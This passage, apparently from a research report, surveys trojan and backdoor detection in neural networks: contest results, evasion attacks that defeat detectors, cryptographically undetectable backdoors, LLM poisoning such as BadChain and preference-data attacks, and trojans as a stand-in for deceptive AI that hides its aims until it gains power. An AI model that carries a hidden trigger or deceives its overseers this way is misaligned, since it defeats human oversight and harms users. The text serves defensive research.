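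Contestants could also tell what a trojan did. The winner named the right target label 98.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Finding the trigger was much harder. The overlap score is the area shared by the real and predicted triggers divided by the total area they cover together, so two equal squares that share 44% of their area score 28%. A perfect score may not have been possible, because planting one trigger can accidentally create others that also work, although the organizers tried to prevent this.

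### When contestants built the trojans

The best entries in the evasion track reduced one detector's performance to chance, even though the server had trained that detector on the submitted networks. As far as Mazeika and colleagues knew, nobody had completely evaded it under those conditions before.

The other two detectors were fixed, however, and the scoring rewarded contestants for pushing those detectors' AUCs below 0.5. This was a flaw, because a detector with an AUC far below 0.5 is useful to a defender, who can reverse its answers. Even allowing for this, the winning trojans were harder to detect than the organizers' own.

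The organizers then held a final round. They used the evasion method of the second-place team, NJUST, instead of the first-place method they had planned to use, to make 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them trojaned. They released no labeled examples because they wanted to test detectors that teams had already built, as they explained in the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Final Round Dataset* post. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.60 on these networks, and the other two published detectors had about 0.5. Two contestants' detectors ranked every trojaned network above every clean one.

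One of the two was Di Tang, who had also won the evasion track. Reese and colleagues list him among the performers at Indiana University Bloomington, whose team earned the other perfect score. A Purdue and Rutgers team came second in both analysis contests. Although the challenge was independent of TrojAI's funding and rules, much of the best work came from TrojAI researchers.

The organizers concluded that a new detector may still catch a trojan that gets past existing ones. But the contest gave defenders some advantages. NJUST had optimized its trojans against the server's detectors but never got a chance to adapt them to the winning detectors, as an attacker in a real arms race would. The networks were five-layer digit classifiers, and ICSI's results suggest that trojans stand out more in small networks. The rules let contestants use statistics from the whole test set, which a buyer with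 one suspicious model can't do. The 97% requirement also ruled out weaker trojans, which had thrown off some of the detectors in TrojAI's language-model tests.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged the concern that contestants in the evasion track would invent better attacks. They replied that the track used only toy networks and that, if serious undetectable attacks exist, defenders are better off knowing.

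### The 2023 language-model edition

A private donor sponsored the next edition, and most of its organizers came from universities and the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. According to the task page on CodaLab, the contest platform, contestants received a single language model containing 1,000 trojans. Each trojan linked a trigger text to a target text, and each of the 100 targets had ten triggers.

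Contestants got all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80. This is a different problem from TrojAI's. Nobody had to decide whether the model was trojaned, and everybody knew what the trojans would make it write. (A separate track involved provoking bad behavior from a model trained to avoid it.)

The task had two versions, which used models from the open Pythia family with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) page lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger. Far fewer appeared in the final rankings, where Suri reports finishing ninth of 26 and seventh of 16 (*My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*).

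For each target, contestants submitted 20 candidate triggers, and the organizers averaged two scores. One measured how closely the candidates matched the planted triggers, and the other measured how well they worked. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the first, called recall, as

$$R = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\;\max_{1 \le k \le 20}\;\text{BLEU}(c_k,\, t_j)$$

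for a single target, where $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ are its planted triggers and $c_1, \dots, c_{20}$ are the candidates. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. Recall therefore takes each planted trigger, finds the candidate most like it, and averages the similarities. The second score, REASR (reverse-engineered attack success rate), feeds each candidate to the model and uses BLEU to compare the output with the target.

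These are the results for the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences sampled at random | 0.14 to 0.17 | not given |
| UAT, a standard search method | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA, a standard search method | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses gradients to list promising replacements for each token in a candidate input, tries a random selection of them and keeps the best. The winning team's version found inputs that produced the target almost perfectly, and most contestants came close. But the winning inputs resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did.

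Random sentences from a similar source get some recall credit because they happen to share words with the triggers. The team's recall of 0.167 therefore doesn't mean that it found 17% of the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the random score at 0.14 and the winner's lead at 0.027. If the random score is 0.17, at the upper end of the range that Maloyan and colleagues give, the winner had no lead.

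This was partly because the planted triggers weren't the inputs that worked best. Contestants could change a few words of a real trigger and get an input that produced the target more reliably, so a search for the best input would miss the real one. For the final phase, the organizers planted the trojans more tightly in the models. Finding a better input then took more steps, but the real triggers still didn't consistently stand out. One team found that searches went much faster when they started from a trigger for an unrelated target. The trojans seem to have been connected inside the model in a way nobody has explained.

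So an input that makes a language model write a chosen sentence is poor evidence that somebody planted a trojan. GCG was built to attack chat models that nobody had trojaned. The contest also included no clean models, so it couldn't measure how much easier the search is when a trojan is present, and trigger-inversion detectors depend on that comparison. BAIT's perfect score a few months later in TrojAI's April 2024 round doesn't contradict this, because BAIT searches for the response instead of the trigger.

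Failing to find the planted trigger matters most after detection. An investigator might want to know which phrase the attacker meant to use, and a company might want to train the model to ignore it. If the company trains on other phrases that also activate the trojan, the planted trigger may still work, much as the *Sleeper Agents* trojans survived training against other prompts. Maloyan and colleagues add that a real defender would probably be worse off than the contestants, with no list of malicious outputs and no known triggers.

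### A stand-in for deception

The organizers of these contests were worried about sabotage, but also about capabilities that emerge in a model without its makers noticing. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt discuss trojans alongside such capabilities and list hidden functions in models among the field's open problems. Their security example is a face-recognition lock that opens for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry, but they single out systems that act over time, where a trigger could set off a coherent and destructive series of actions. Both trojans and emergent capabilities can let a model do something that ordinary testing doesn't reveal, and researchers can create the problem on purpose by planting a trojan.

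On the Trojan Detection Challenge's 2022 website, the organizers make the argument more directly. A future AI system might deceive people without malice, because deception helps it reach its goals or win approval, and then take a treacherous turn once it has enough power. The organizers call trojans the "closest modern analogue" to this risk. If software can find a trojan in a model's weights, it might one day find deception there too.

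The obvious objection is that a planted trojan may look nothing like deception that a model developed itself. Whoever plants a trojan picks a trigger and trains the model to respond to it in a set way. A deceptive model would have to judge from many clues whether anyone was watching, and its bad behavior would follow from its goals and vary with the situation. Planting a trojan also adds a step to training. The detectors that did so well in 2022 learned to tell networks that had been through this step from networks that hadn't, but a model that became deceptive during normal training wouldn't have been through it. Anthropic's researchers raised a similar doubt about the probes that detected their sleeper agents.

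Defenders of the analogy can reply that planted trojans give researchers models to practice on, with known hidden behaviors to check their detectors against. Researchers can't get a model that has become deceptive by itself on demand, and if they had one, they wouldn't know what their detectors should find. And if a method can't find a simple planted behavior, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler one.

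This reply works better for failures than for successes. It makes *Sleeper Agents* worrying, because standard safety training failed on a fairly simple case, but it gives little reason to find the perfect AUC in the 2022 final round reassuring about deceptive AI. Even failures don't always carry over to deceptive AI. An attacker can use cryptography to hide a trojan, but there is no particular reason to expect normal training to do so by accident, so a detector that misses a cryptographic trojan might still catch a deceptive model.

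### Proofs that some trojans are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) studied the cryptographic case in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a customer who pays a company to train a classifier. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. They call the backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test $D$,

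$$\big|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\big| \leq \text{negl}(n)$$

where $h$ is an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ is a backdoored one, and $D$ outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. The right side is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as $n$, which is roughly the length of the key, grows. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$. In TrojAI's terms, no detector that a buyer could afford to run would have an AUC noticeably different from 0.5.

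They proved two main results, which differ in what the buyer can see.

In the black-box result, the buyer can only feed inputs to the model and read its answers. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a signature check to a finished model. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company chose, and otherwise it gives its normal one. Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ would require forging a signature. The method works for any classifier, and it guarantees that the backdoored model is as accurate as the original, since a measurable difference in accuracy would reveal inputs on which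 they differ.

TrojAI's buyer has the weights, though, and could find the signature check by examining the network. The white-box result covers a buyer who sees everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer is drawn at random and training adjusts only what comes after it. The company cheats on the random draw and does the rest honestly. Its draw looks like ordinary noise but contains a secret direction, and moving an input slightly in that direction flips the answer. Telling the fake draw from a real one would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is believed to be hard because it is connected to the lattice problems behind much of the newer cryptography. (They give a similar construction for a simple network with one random hidden layer, based on a different hardness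 assumption.)

The training data in this construction is clean, so checking it wouldn't help. A certificate that the model resists adversarial examples wouldn't help either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a model can be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input can be slightly altered to change the model's answer.

The theorems show that a skilled attacker can build certain trojans that no efficient test will find, not that trojans in general are undetectable. An attacker who poisons a dataset and trains normally has no such guarantee, and detectors in TrojAI and the 2022 challenge caught many trojans made that way. The white-box proof also doesn't cover networks whose layers are all trained, as they were in nearly every model in those contests.

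Later researchers have narrowed that gap. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended the white-box guarantee to deep networks that a vendor has obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that nobody can read how they work. The obfuscation this requires is still far too slow for practical use, and a buyer could refuse a scrambled model. Draguns and colleagues (2024) used cryptographic circuits to build trojans into language models, so that even someone with all the weights can't feasibly find an input that activates them. This guarantee covers only the trigger, so a buyer might still notice that the weights look strange.

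### Removing a trojan without finding it

If detection can be impossible, a buyer might skip it and repair every model. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) worked out when this is provably safe. Their method depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker can't change, and makes no assumptions about how the trojan works.

A simple case shows the idea. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the correct answer $f(x)$ is 1 if there is an odd number of 1s in certain positions and 0 otherwise. Let $\oplus$ mean adding bits without carrying, so that $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. Then for any two strings $x$ and $r$,

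$$f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r)$$

A buyer who wants the answer for $x$ can get it from a suspicious model in four steps:

1. Pick a random string $r$.
2. Ask the model about $r$ and about $x \oplus r$, but never about $x$ itself.
3. Combine the two answers with $\oplus$.
4. Repeat with new random strings and take the majority answer.

Each string the model receives looks completely random, so any trigger in $x$ gets scrambled before it reaches the model. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of all possible inputs, including every input with a working trigger. Each of the two answers then has a 1% chance of being wrong, so their combination has at most a 2% chance. With five repetitions, the majority answer is wrong less than once in 10,000 times, even if the attacker chose $x$. The buyer gets this answer without learning whether the model had a trojan.

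Goldwasser and colleagues proved such results for two kinds of mitigation. Global mitigation produces a new model without the backdoor, provided that the correct answers are close to a Fourier-heavy function, which is roughly one that a few strong patterns like the odd-or-even rule can describe. Local mitigation corrects the answer for one input at a time. It takes less computing and applies when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs. Both work without access to the weights.

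The theorem applies only when the buyer knows this much about the correct answers. No simple equation connects the pixels of a photograph to whether it shows a stop sign, and adding a random image to the photograph would just produce noise. The same is true of most text. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the image classifiers and language models in TrojAI's mitigation rounds, where the teams had to rely on methods without such guarantees.

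This paper appeared in November 2024 and is probably the theoretical evidence for removal that Reese and colleagues cite. IARPA had been funding work on mitigation since 2022, and both of the program's mitigation rounds had opened before the paper appeared, so the theory can't have prompted them.

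## How far the program shaped backdoor research

IARPA was funding mitigation before Goldwasser and colleagues published their theory of it, but that doesn't mean the theorists got the idea from TrojAI. The same caution applies to the larger claims the program's managers make about its influence. In a 2024 IARPA article, Reese said the program's partners had made "an outsized impact in scientific literature". In the final report, Reese and colleagues write that backdoor research was "in its infancy" when TrojAI began and is now an established field. They also credit the program with helping to turn trojans "from an academic curiosity into a recognized national security concern". That claim is partly circular, since an intelligence agency had already recognized the concern when it started the program.

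A December 2020 copy of IARPA's program page, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI)*, lists "Trojan detection" as a research area alongside AI security and explainable AI. It is hard to tell whether other researchers organized their work around that category, because the evidence is scattered across paper titles, contest entries and the benchmarks researchers chose.

### The program's own papers

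Reese put the output at "a bit more than 150 publications" in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, an article based on an interview with him. An appendix to the final report lists 127 papers by the performers and test laboratories, and warns that the list isn't complete. Sorting them by the words in their titles gives these counts:

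| Year listed | Papers | "Backdoor" in title | "Trojan" in title | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2021 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| 2022 | 24 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| 2023 | 35 | 15 | 4 | 17 |
| 2024 | 35 | 12 | 5 | 18 |
| 2025 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 127 | 43 | 25 | 60 |

The counts include variants such as "trojaned" and "backdooring", and one title from 2023 contains both words. The years come from the appendix, which dates some papers later than they first appeared. For example, it lists a paper on dynamic backdoor attacks that appeared in March 2020 under 2022.

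Only 67 of the 127 titles mention trojans or backdoors. A few of the other 60 papers cover the subject in different words, such as one on detecting poisoned text. But the list also includes papers on approximating large matrices, pruning language models and finding the causes of self-driving accidents. Some of the mathematics may have helped ICSI with its weight analysis. Still, the figure of 150 measures these research groups' output over five years, and perhaps half of that output was work on trojans.

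The quality of the venues is easier to defend, since sixteen of the papers appeared at the four leading academic security conferences (IEEE Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS). Nine of those have "trojan" or "backdoor" in the title. The appendix cites 82 papers as preprints, but some of them also appeared at conferences and so went through peer review.

Judging by their titles, at least 17 of the 67 papers present a new way to plant a trojan, which is surprising because the program's solicitation excluded new attacks from funding. They include GRASP, the attack on trigger inversion, and LOTUS, whose title describes "evasive and resilient backdoor attacks". Reese and colleagues don't separate the papers that IARPA paid for from the teams' other work in those years, so these new attacks may have had other funding, but they are still part of TrojAI's published legacy.

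### "Trojan" and "backdoor"

TrojAI's own researchers used "backdoor" in 43 paper titles and the program's term, "trojan", in 25. The gap was widest in 2023, at 15 to 4. This suggests that TrojAI did not define the field, because if it had, even researchers outside the program might have adopted its term.

Where they presented their work helps explain this. A 2023 program paper on "a trojaned twin model" appeared at a workshop on backdoor attacks and defenses at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Another, on "universal trojan signatures" in game-playing agents, went to a NeurIPS workshop on backdoors in deep learning. Li calls the whole field "backdoor learning" in his public reading list, *Backdoor Learning Resources*, and in the survey he and his colleagues published in 2022. Even the final report's literature review has "backdoor" in nearly all its headings, and IARPA says on its program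 page that trojan attacks are "also called backdoor attacks".

Researchers kept using the word "trojan" in the wider literature. VisionBib, a bibliography of computer-vision research, indexes titles under both "trojan" and "backdoor". Several of the "trojan" titles concern attacks that flip individual bits in a model's stored weights. But a paper's use of the word doesn't prove that IARPA influenced it, because Geigel had already used it in 2013 and Liu, Xie and Srivastava in 2017.

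TrojAI is more likely to have contributed the narrower phrase "trojan detection". The 2022 NeurIPS contest used the phrase in its title, and its organizers credited the program, although they ran the contest independently and trained their own models. The terminology suggests that TrojAI helped establish one task within a field that already had another name.

### A standard that few outsiders entered

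Reese and colleagues write that the program's datasets "have become a standard in AI safety research", but in the same chapter they write, "we had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved". Both could be true if many researchers downloaded the models and few entered the contests.

Some evidence supports the second statement. The leaderboard was open to anyone, and IARPA was still inviting outside researchers to use it in 2024. In *Round9 is Live on the Leaderboard* (2022), a message to the TrojAI mailing list, the organizers asked teams that hadn't submitted "in awhile" to consider doing so. The web copy of that message shows 21 views, compared with 49 for the Round 1 results announcement. Subscribers could read the messages by email, so these numbers are only a weak sign of declining interest.

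The outside teams are hard to count. Contestants chose their own team names, according to NIST's guide to the leaderboard, and when NIST announced the four teams that passed Round 1, it did not note which were under contract. A name such as Perspecta is easy to trace to a contractor, but IceTorch and trojaicy are not.

The design of the contests probably kept some outsiders away. They had to get research code to run unattended on NIST's server, where debugging was slow. The performers were paid to do this, but a graduate student with a new detector could instead download the training models and publish results on those without appearing on the leaderboard.

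If many students did so, many outside papers should include results on TrojAI models. Reese and colleagues call the datasets a standard without giving a count of such papers. Reese was more cautious in his interview with SIGNAL Media, saying that much of the data "really seems to be a standard". His one example was the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. He said a team there had used TrojAI data to develop something like a firewall for agents that learn by trial and error, and had presented it at Black Hat, a security conference.

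Peraton, one of the program's main contractors, repeated the claim in stronger terms. Its *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* (2025) is a promotional summary of the SIGNAL article. Reese had said the data "seems to be" a standard, but the summary calls it "widely adopted" and cites the Turing Institute as an example of the program's "broad influence". It names no additional users. Peraton and Reese, who managed the program, both had reasons to describe it favorably. The SIGNAL article quotes nobody from the Turing Institute or any other outside group.

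The performers' own experiments give partial evidence of the program's influence, because these researchers knew TrojAI's data well and had good reason to use it. Purdue's team relied on it heavily for text, drawing more than nine in ten of the models in its tests of DBS from TrojAI. But the team tested FeatureRE and UNICORN mostly on standard academic image datasets, and BAIT mostly on language models it had made itself. TrojAI's models seem to have been one useful benchmark among several, even for the performers.

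### Benchmarks for other kinds of research

TrojAI's datasets are limited to already trained models. These suit research on detecting or removing trojans, but researchers who develop new attacks or ways to filter training data have to train models themselves, so they need a different kind of benchmark.

BackdoorLLM, which Reese and colleagues call one of the first benchmarks for backdoor attacks on large language models, was built for that purpose. It differs from TrojAI's language-model rounds in most respects:

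| | TrojAI's language-model rounds | BackdoorLLM |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers get | Finished models | Software for training and testing trojaned models |
| How the trojan gets in | Further training on altered text | Altered data, edited weights, steering of internal activations, or misleading reasoning steps |
| Models | Llama and Gemma | Several, including Llama and Mistral |
| Main question | Can software find or remove the trojan? | How well do different attacks work? |

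BackdoorLLM and TrojAI share Llama models and poisoned training data, but little else. BackdoorLLM reports that even a trojan with a low success rate can make jailbreaks much more effective, which agrees with the TrojAI evaluators' warning about weak trojans.

The attacks on reasoning steps don't fit TrojAI's threat model. In BadChain, for example, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the worked examples in a prompt, along with an extra step that leads to a wrong answer. The model then copies this step when a question contains the trigger. BadChain needs no access to the training data or the weights, and it succeeded 97% of the time on average against OpenAI's GPT-4. A buyer who inspected the model's weights would find nothing, because the malicious part is in the prompt.

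TrojAI could have been influential without every backdoor benchmark resembling its rounds. But because some benchmarks differ, its data could at most be a standard for people who inspect and repair finished models, not for AI safety research as a whole.

### What grew without TrojAI

The final report's literature review is an unintended test of the program's influence. Its computer vision section describes three attacks and five defenses as examples of how the field developed, and its language model section describes six attacks. None of those 14 works appears in the appendix of TrojAI publications.

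This partly reflects how Reese and colleagues organized the report, since later chapters cover the performers' methods in detail. Guanhong Tao, who co-wrote one of the 14, is also an author on about 20 of the program's papers. People who worked on TrojAI took their expertise to other projects, which a list of publications doesn't show well. Even so, it is striking that the program's managers could describe recent attacks without citing the program.

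Several of those attacks target stages of training that TrojAI hardly examined. Companies often train language models on people's judgments of which answers are better. Rando and Tramèr showed that an attacker who corrupts these judgments can plant a phrase that makes the model comply with any harmful request. The attack needed about 5% mislabeled data for models of up to 13 billion parameters. In a later study of direct preference optimization, a simpler way of training on the same kind of judgments, 0.5% could be enough. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that TrojAI had few opportunities to study these stages.

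Work on the training data itself was also well under way elsewhere. In September 2020, three months after the first round opened, Taylor Kulp-McDowall of IARPA sent the mailing list *Some New AI Trojan Papers!* (2020), an email listing recent papers with one-sentence summaries. One paper proposed a training procedure that resists backdoors, and another described a poisoning attack whose altered examples keep their correct labels and look normal to people. TrojAI's staff were following this research and adding it to a public reading list, but they had put most of it outside the program's scope.

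With language models, the field influenced the program more than the reverse. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the same month IARPA briefed would-be applicants on TrojAI. The program held its first round on large language models five years later, after Meta had released models whose weights researchers could use. By then Anthropic had published *Sleeper Agents*, which probably did more than any TrojAI round to interest AI safety researchers in trojans.

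### What TrojAI plausibly changed

The strongest case for TrojAI's influence concerns detectors trained on large populations of models. Training such a detector requires hundreds of clean and trojaned models. NIST needed five to ten hours to train a simple image classifier, so 1,000 of them would occupy one high-end graphics processor for 208 to 417 days. NIST repeatedly made large sets of models and gave them away, which a university group could do but would rarely choose to do for one paper.

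The results on weight analysis depended on that supply. Peraton's team could test one linear classifier on six rounds, and ICSI could find that its statistics worked on PDF classifiers but performed poorly on botnet classifiers, because others had already made the models. Otherwise, probably no one would have paid for the same range of experiments.

The idea wasn't exclusive to the program, however. Kolouri and colleagues (2020) and Xu and colleagues (2021) also trained classifiers to tell trojaned networks from clean ones, and neither paper is in TrojAI's list. Researchers would probably have pursued the approach without IARPA, but on fewer and smaller collections of models.

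TrojAI probably also brought backdoor research to new kinds of AI sooner. The early literature was mostly about images, and NIST's rounds gave several teams a reason to work on object detectors, malware classifiers and game-playing agents. The Turing Institute's project, the only outside use that Reese named, involved game-playing agents. The appendix contains five papers on trojans in models of source code, although none of the language-model rounds tested code. The program's funding or contacts may have helped that work even without a contest.

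The case that TrojAI shaped research on trigger inversion is weaker. Neural Cleanse already existed, and Xiangyu Zhang and Shiqing Ma had been publishing on trojans since 2017. They would very likely have continued without the program. The contests still gave them harder triggers and a reason to reduce computing time, which shaped K-Arm in particular.

Details that point to a particular source, such as a paper that tests its detector on NIST's models, are better evidence of TrojAI's influence than a count of backdoor papers before and after 2020. A rise in papers would be consistent with a large effect from TrojAI, a small one or none, because machine learning as a whole was growing quickly, and so was its use in products that people might want to attack. Other funders were also active, including Open Philanthropy, which paid for the prizes in the 2022 NeurIPS contest, and DARPA, whose GARD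 program worked on defenses against attacks on AI.

### Impact and lessons in the final report

The concluding chapter's section on "Commercial and Governmental Impact" is mostly about the impact trojans could have. Reese and colleagues warn of power outages and deaths on the battlefield, and argue that companies need to check where their models come from. They don't name any agency or company that uses a TrojAI detector.

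They also recommend that organizations set up a dedicated team or a certification body, neither of which exists yet, to test models before critical use. Reese told SIGNAL he hoped for commercial antivirus software for models and an equivalent of Underwriters Laboratories, the company that tests electrical products for safety, to assess models the government was thinking of buying. Asked about the teams' plans, he said some might start companies but he couldn't say.

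Among government agencies, NIST has most clearly taken up the program's work, though it was already part of the program. It catalogs the model collections under both "Trojan Detection" and "Adversarial Machine Learning", the broader study of attacks on learning systems. That makes the data easier to find, but it doesn't show that other agencies have changed how they buy or test AI.

Reese and colleagues are more candid about the program's lessons than about its impact. They write that many detectors were extremely sensitive to changes in configuration, and conclude that teams had put a lot of effort into tuning for each round. They also say that moving a method to a new kind of AI took significant work, even when the general idea stayed the same. This is a serious shortcoming for an agency that hoped for "easily integrable software", as IARPA's program page puts it. The agency would instead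 be getting methods and people who know how to adapt them.

Another lesson is that a detector should be able to explain its findings to people. The evaluators tried to improve on the strange patterns that trigger inversion produces with a method called FEUD, which has three steps:

1. Search for a trigger in the usual way, while discouraging patterns that simply resemble the target class.
2. Use an image-captioning model to describe the result in words.
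3. Give the description and the pattern to an image generator, which redraws the trigger as something more recognizable.

FEUD was an entry in a 2024 competition on interpreting image networks, organized by an outside group. One hundred people tried to identify each recovered trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With FEUD's pictures, 92% recognized a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognized elephant skin and 3% an apple. FEUD had the second-highest average among the competitors. Its failures could mislead an investigator, because its generator produces a realistic picture even when the search has found the wrong thing. For the wood-grain trigger, FEUD produced a description of birds on a branch.

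Reese and colleagues also report mixed results from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that people may be able to interpret. Researchers had difficulty isolating a trojan's features with this method unless they guided it with labeled examples, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples.

### After the last round

The performers finished their work in December 2024, which is also the date of the last dataset. SIGNAL reported that the test laboratories would finish early in 2025 with a report that "may or may not be publicly released", and IARPA did publish it. The solicitation is closed, but IARPA's program page still links to the leaderboard, the documentation and the datasets.

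In May 2025 NIST also released the 28,235 models it had left out of the official rounds, bringing the total to 47,499. More than half of the additional models come from the sentiment-classification round of March 2021. NIST warns in its catalog entry, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge - Leftovers*, that these models "should not be considered high quality" and may be unfit for their stated purpose. They may still be useful for studying weak trojans, and the evaluators had already used some of NIST's rejected models that way.

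Researchers who continue the work will need new models. Reese and colleagues list audio and speech systems, advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the areas that TrojAI didn't cover. They also call for removal methods with provable guarantees and for defenses that stop a system from learning new triggers while it is in use. They write that the program seemed to be "ending too soon" and that other programs at DARPA and IARPA were looking to continue its work, but don't name them.

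## Comparison with DARPA's Explainable AI and GARD programs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had two programs that overlapped with TrojAI. Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) started in May 2017 and was due to finish in 2021. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a four-year program on attacks that fool AI systems. DARPA briefed potential applicants to GARD on 6 February 2019, and IARPA did the same for TrojAI on 26 February.

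All three programs paid several teams to work on AI that people could rely on, and all three had separate evaluators. They differed in what those evaluators could measure and how. (The entries for XAI and GARD come mostly from DARPA's plans, which may have changed along the way.)

| | XAI | GARD | TrojAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program named | A desirable property: models that users can understand | A threat: inputs or training data altered to deceive a model | A fault: a planted behavior that a trigger switches on |
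| Who defined success | The teams at first, later the evaluator with the teams | DARPA set targets, and a government evaluator designed the tests | IARPA set the pass mark, and NIST did the scoring |
| Who held the test data | The teams at first, later the evaluator | The evaluator, using a contractor's test software | NIST, in secret |
| How often teams got scores | Three formal evaluations in four years | Twice a year | About twice a day while a round was open |
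| Could outsiders enter? | No, the evaluations were for funded teams | No, but they could use the software and data | Yes |
| What remained | Software toolkits and a model of how explanations work | Test software, defense tools, a dataset and tutorials | 47,499 models and their documentation |

### Explanations without an answer key

DARPA wanted the users of an AI system to know why it had made a recommendation and when to trust it. For example, an intelligence analyst whose software flags some activity as suspicious would need to know why before spending time on it. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that DARPA chose "explainable" over words such as "interpretable" and "transparent" partly because it was interested in the psychology of explanation.

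Eleven teams built explainable systems, and they had very different ideas of what an explanation was. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons to parts of objects, so its system could report that something was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. The Rutgers team picked out the training examples that best accounted for a model's decision, so a user might see pictures of other bicycles instead. Both explanations could be accurate, but there was no list of correct explanations to check them against.

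DARPA therefore had the teams test their explanations on people. The Naval Research Laboratory, the program's evaluator, drew up a framework with help from psychologists at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. It had five measures of an explanation:

1. how well it met a set of criteria for good explanations
2. how satisfied users were with it
3. how well users could predict what the system would do in new situations
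4. how well users did their task
5. whether users trusted the system when they should and doubted it when they should

Each experiment was to compare the same system with full, partial and no explanations, and to include a standard system that couldn't explain itself.

The measures can disagree. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and users accept or reject each of its recommendations (the numbers are invented):

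| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations that users accept | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong recommendations that users reject | 50% | 20% |
| Correct decisions overall | 66% | 76% |

Users make more correct decisions when given explanations, but they also catch far fewer of the system's mistakes. That trade might be good for sorting photographs but terrible for choosing targets. TrojAI's measures could also disagree, though less seriously. Cross-entropy and AUC could rank detectors differently, but a computer could calculate both in seconds from the same known labels.

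In XAI's first phase, the teams also chose their own test problems. Oregon State built a strategy game, the University of Texas at Dallas used cooking videos, and Charles River Analytics used pedestrian detection and an Atari game. A team's score on one of these problems does not show how it would have done on another. DARPA called measuring explanations "a research challenge in its own right" in its solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), and asked teams to propose their own methods for the first phase. It planned to move everyone to common problems in the second. Gunning and Aha later wrote that the developers and the evaluator would select the second-phase problems together, so the teams seem to have kept some say in the choice.

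Giving teams common problems would have made their results easier to compare, but getting those results would still have taken time. DARPA envisioned automated checks that teams could run at any time, tests with paid online workers perhaps once a month, and intensive user experiments once a year. Only the automated checks could have supported a leaderboard like TrojAI's, and they couldn't measure what DARPA cared about most.

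The XAI teams also kept their software. DARPA told applicants in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that this was "NOT an 'over the fence' evaluation". The systems would run on the teams' own computers, and the evaluator would reach them through a web page. In TrojAI, NIST ran the teams' software on its own computers. The XAI arrangement suits an interactive system with an experimental interface, but it gives the evaluator less control over what it is testing.

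DARPA deserves credit for insisting on experiments with people. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that explainable-AI research often omits such experiments, and one of the researchers complained of a "lack of human validation in a field that claims to support humans". The experiments take time and money, and researchers can publish without them if no evaluator requires them.

It is hard to judge XAI's progress from its planned deliverables. A year after the program's scheduled end, DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a summary on the website of the Pentagon's operational testing office, still refers to AI systems' "current inability to explain their decisions", but this wording closely follows DARPA's original description of the problem and is probably old text rather than an assessment of the program's results.

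### How GARD scored a defense

DARPA (2019) introduced GARD with an example similar to IARPA's for TrojAI, a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. GARD's main subject was adversarial examples, but it also covered data poisoning, and DARPA planned to add backdoor attacks to the tests in the second phase. The two programs therefore overlapped, but defenders in GARD could change how a model was trained, while those in TrojAI had only the finished model.

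The two agencies also disagreed about detection, which was TrojAI's original purpose. DARPA excluded methods "that focus solely on attack detection" from GARD because detecting an attack doesn't make the system work. GARD's teams had to keep a model accurate while it was under attack.

That can be measured without asking anybody's opinion, because the evaluator knows that a picture of a stop sign shows a stop sign. The solicitation, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), defines two scores in terms of four accuracies:

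- $N$: no attack and no defense
- $P$: an attack and no defense
- $B$: an attack and an existing defense
- $M$: an attack and the team's new defense

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

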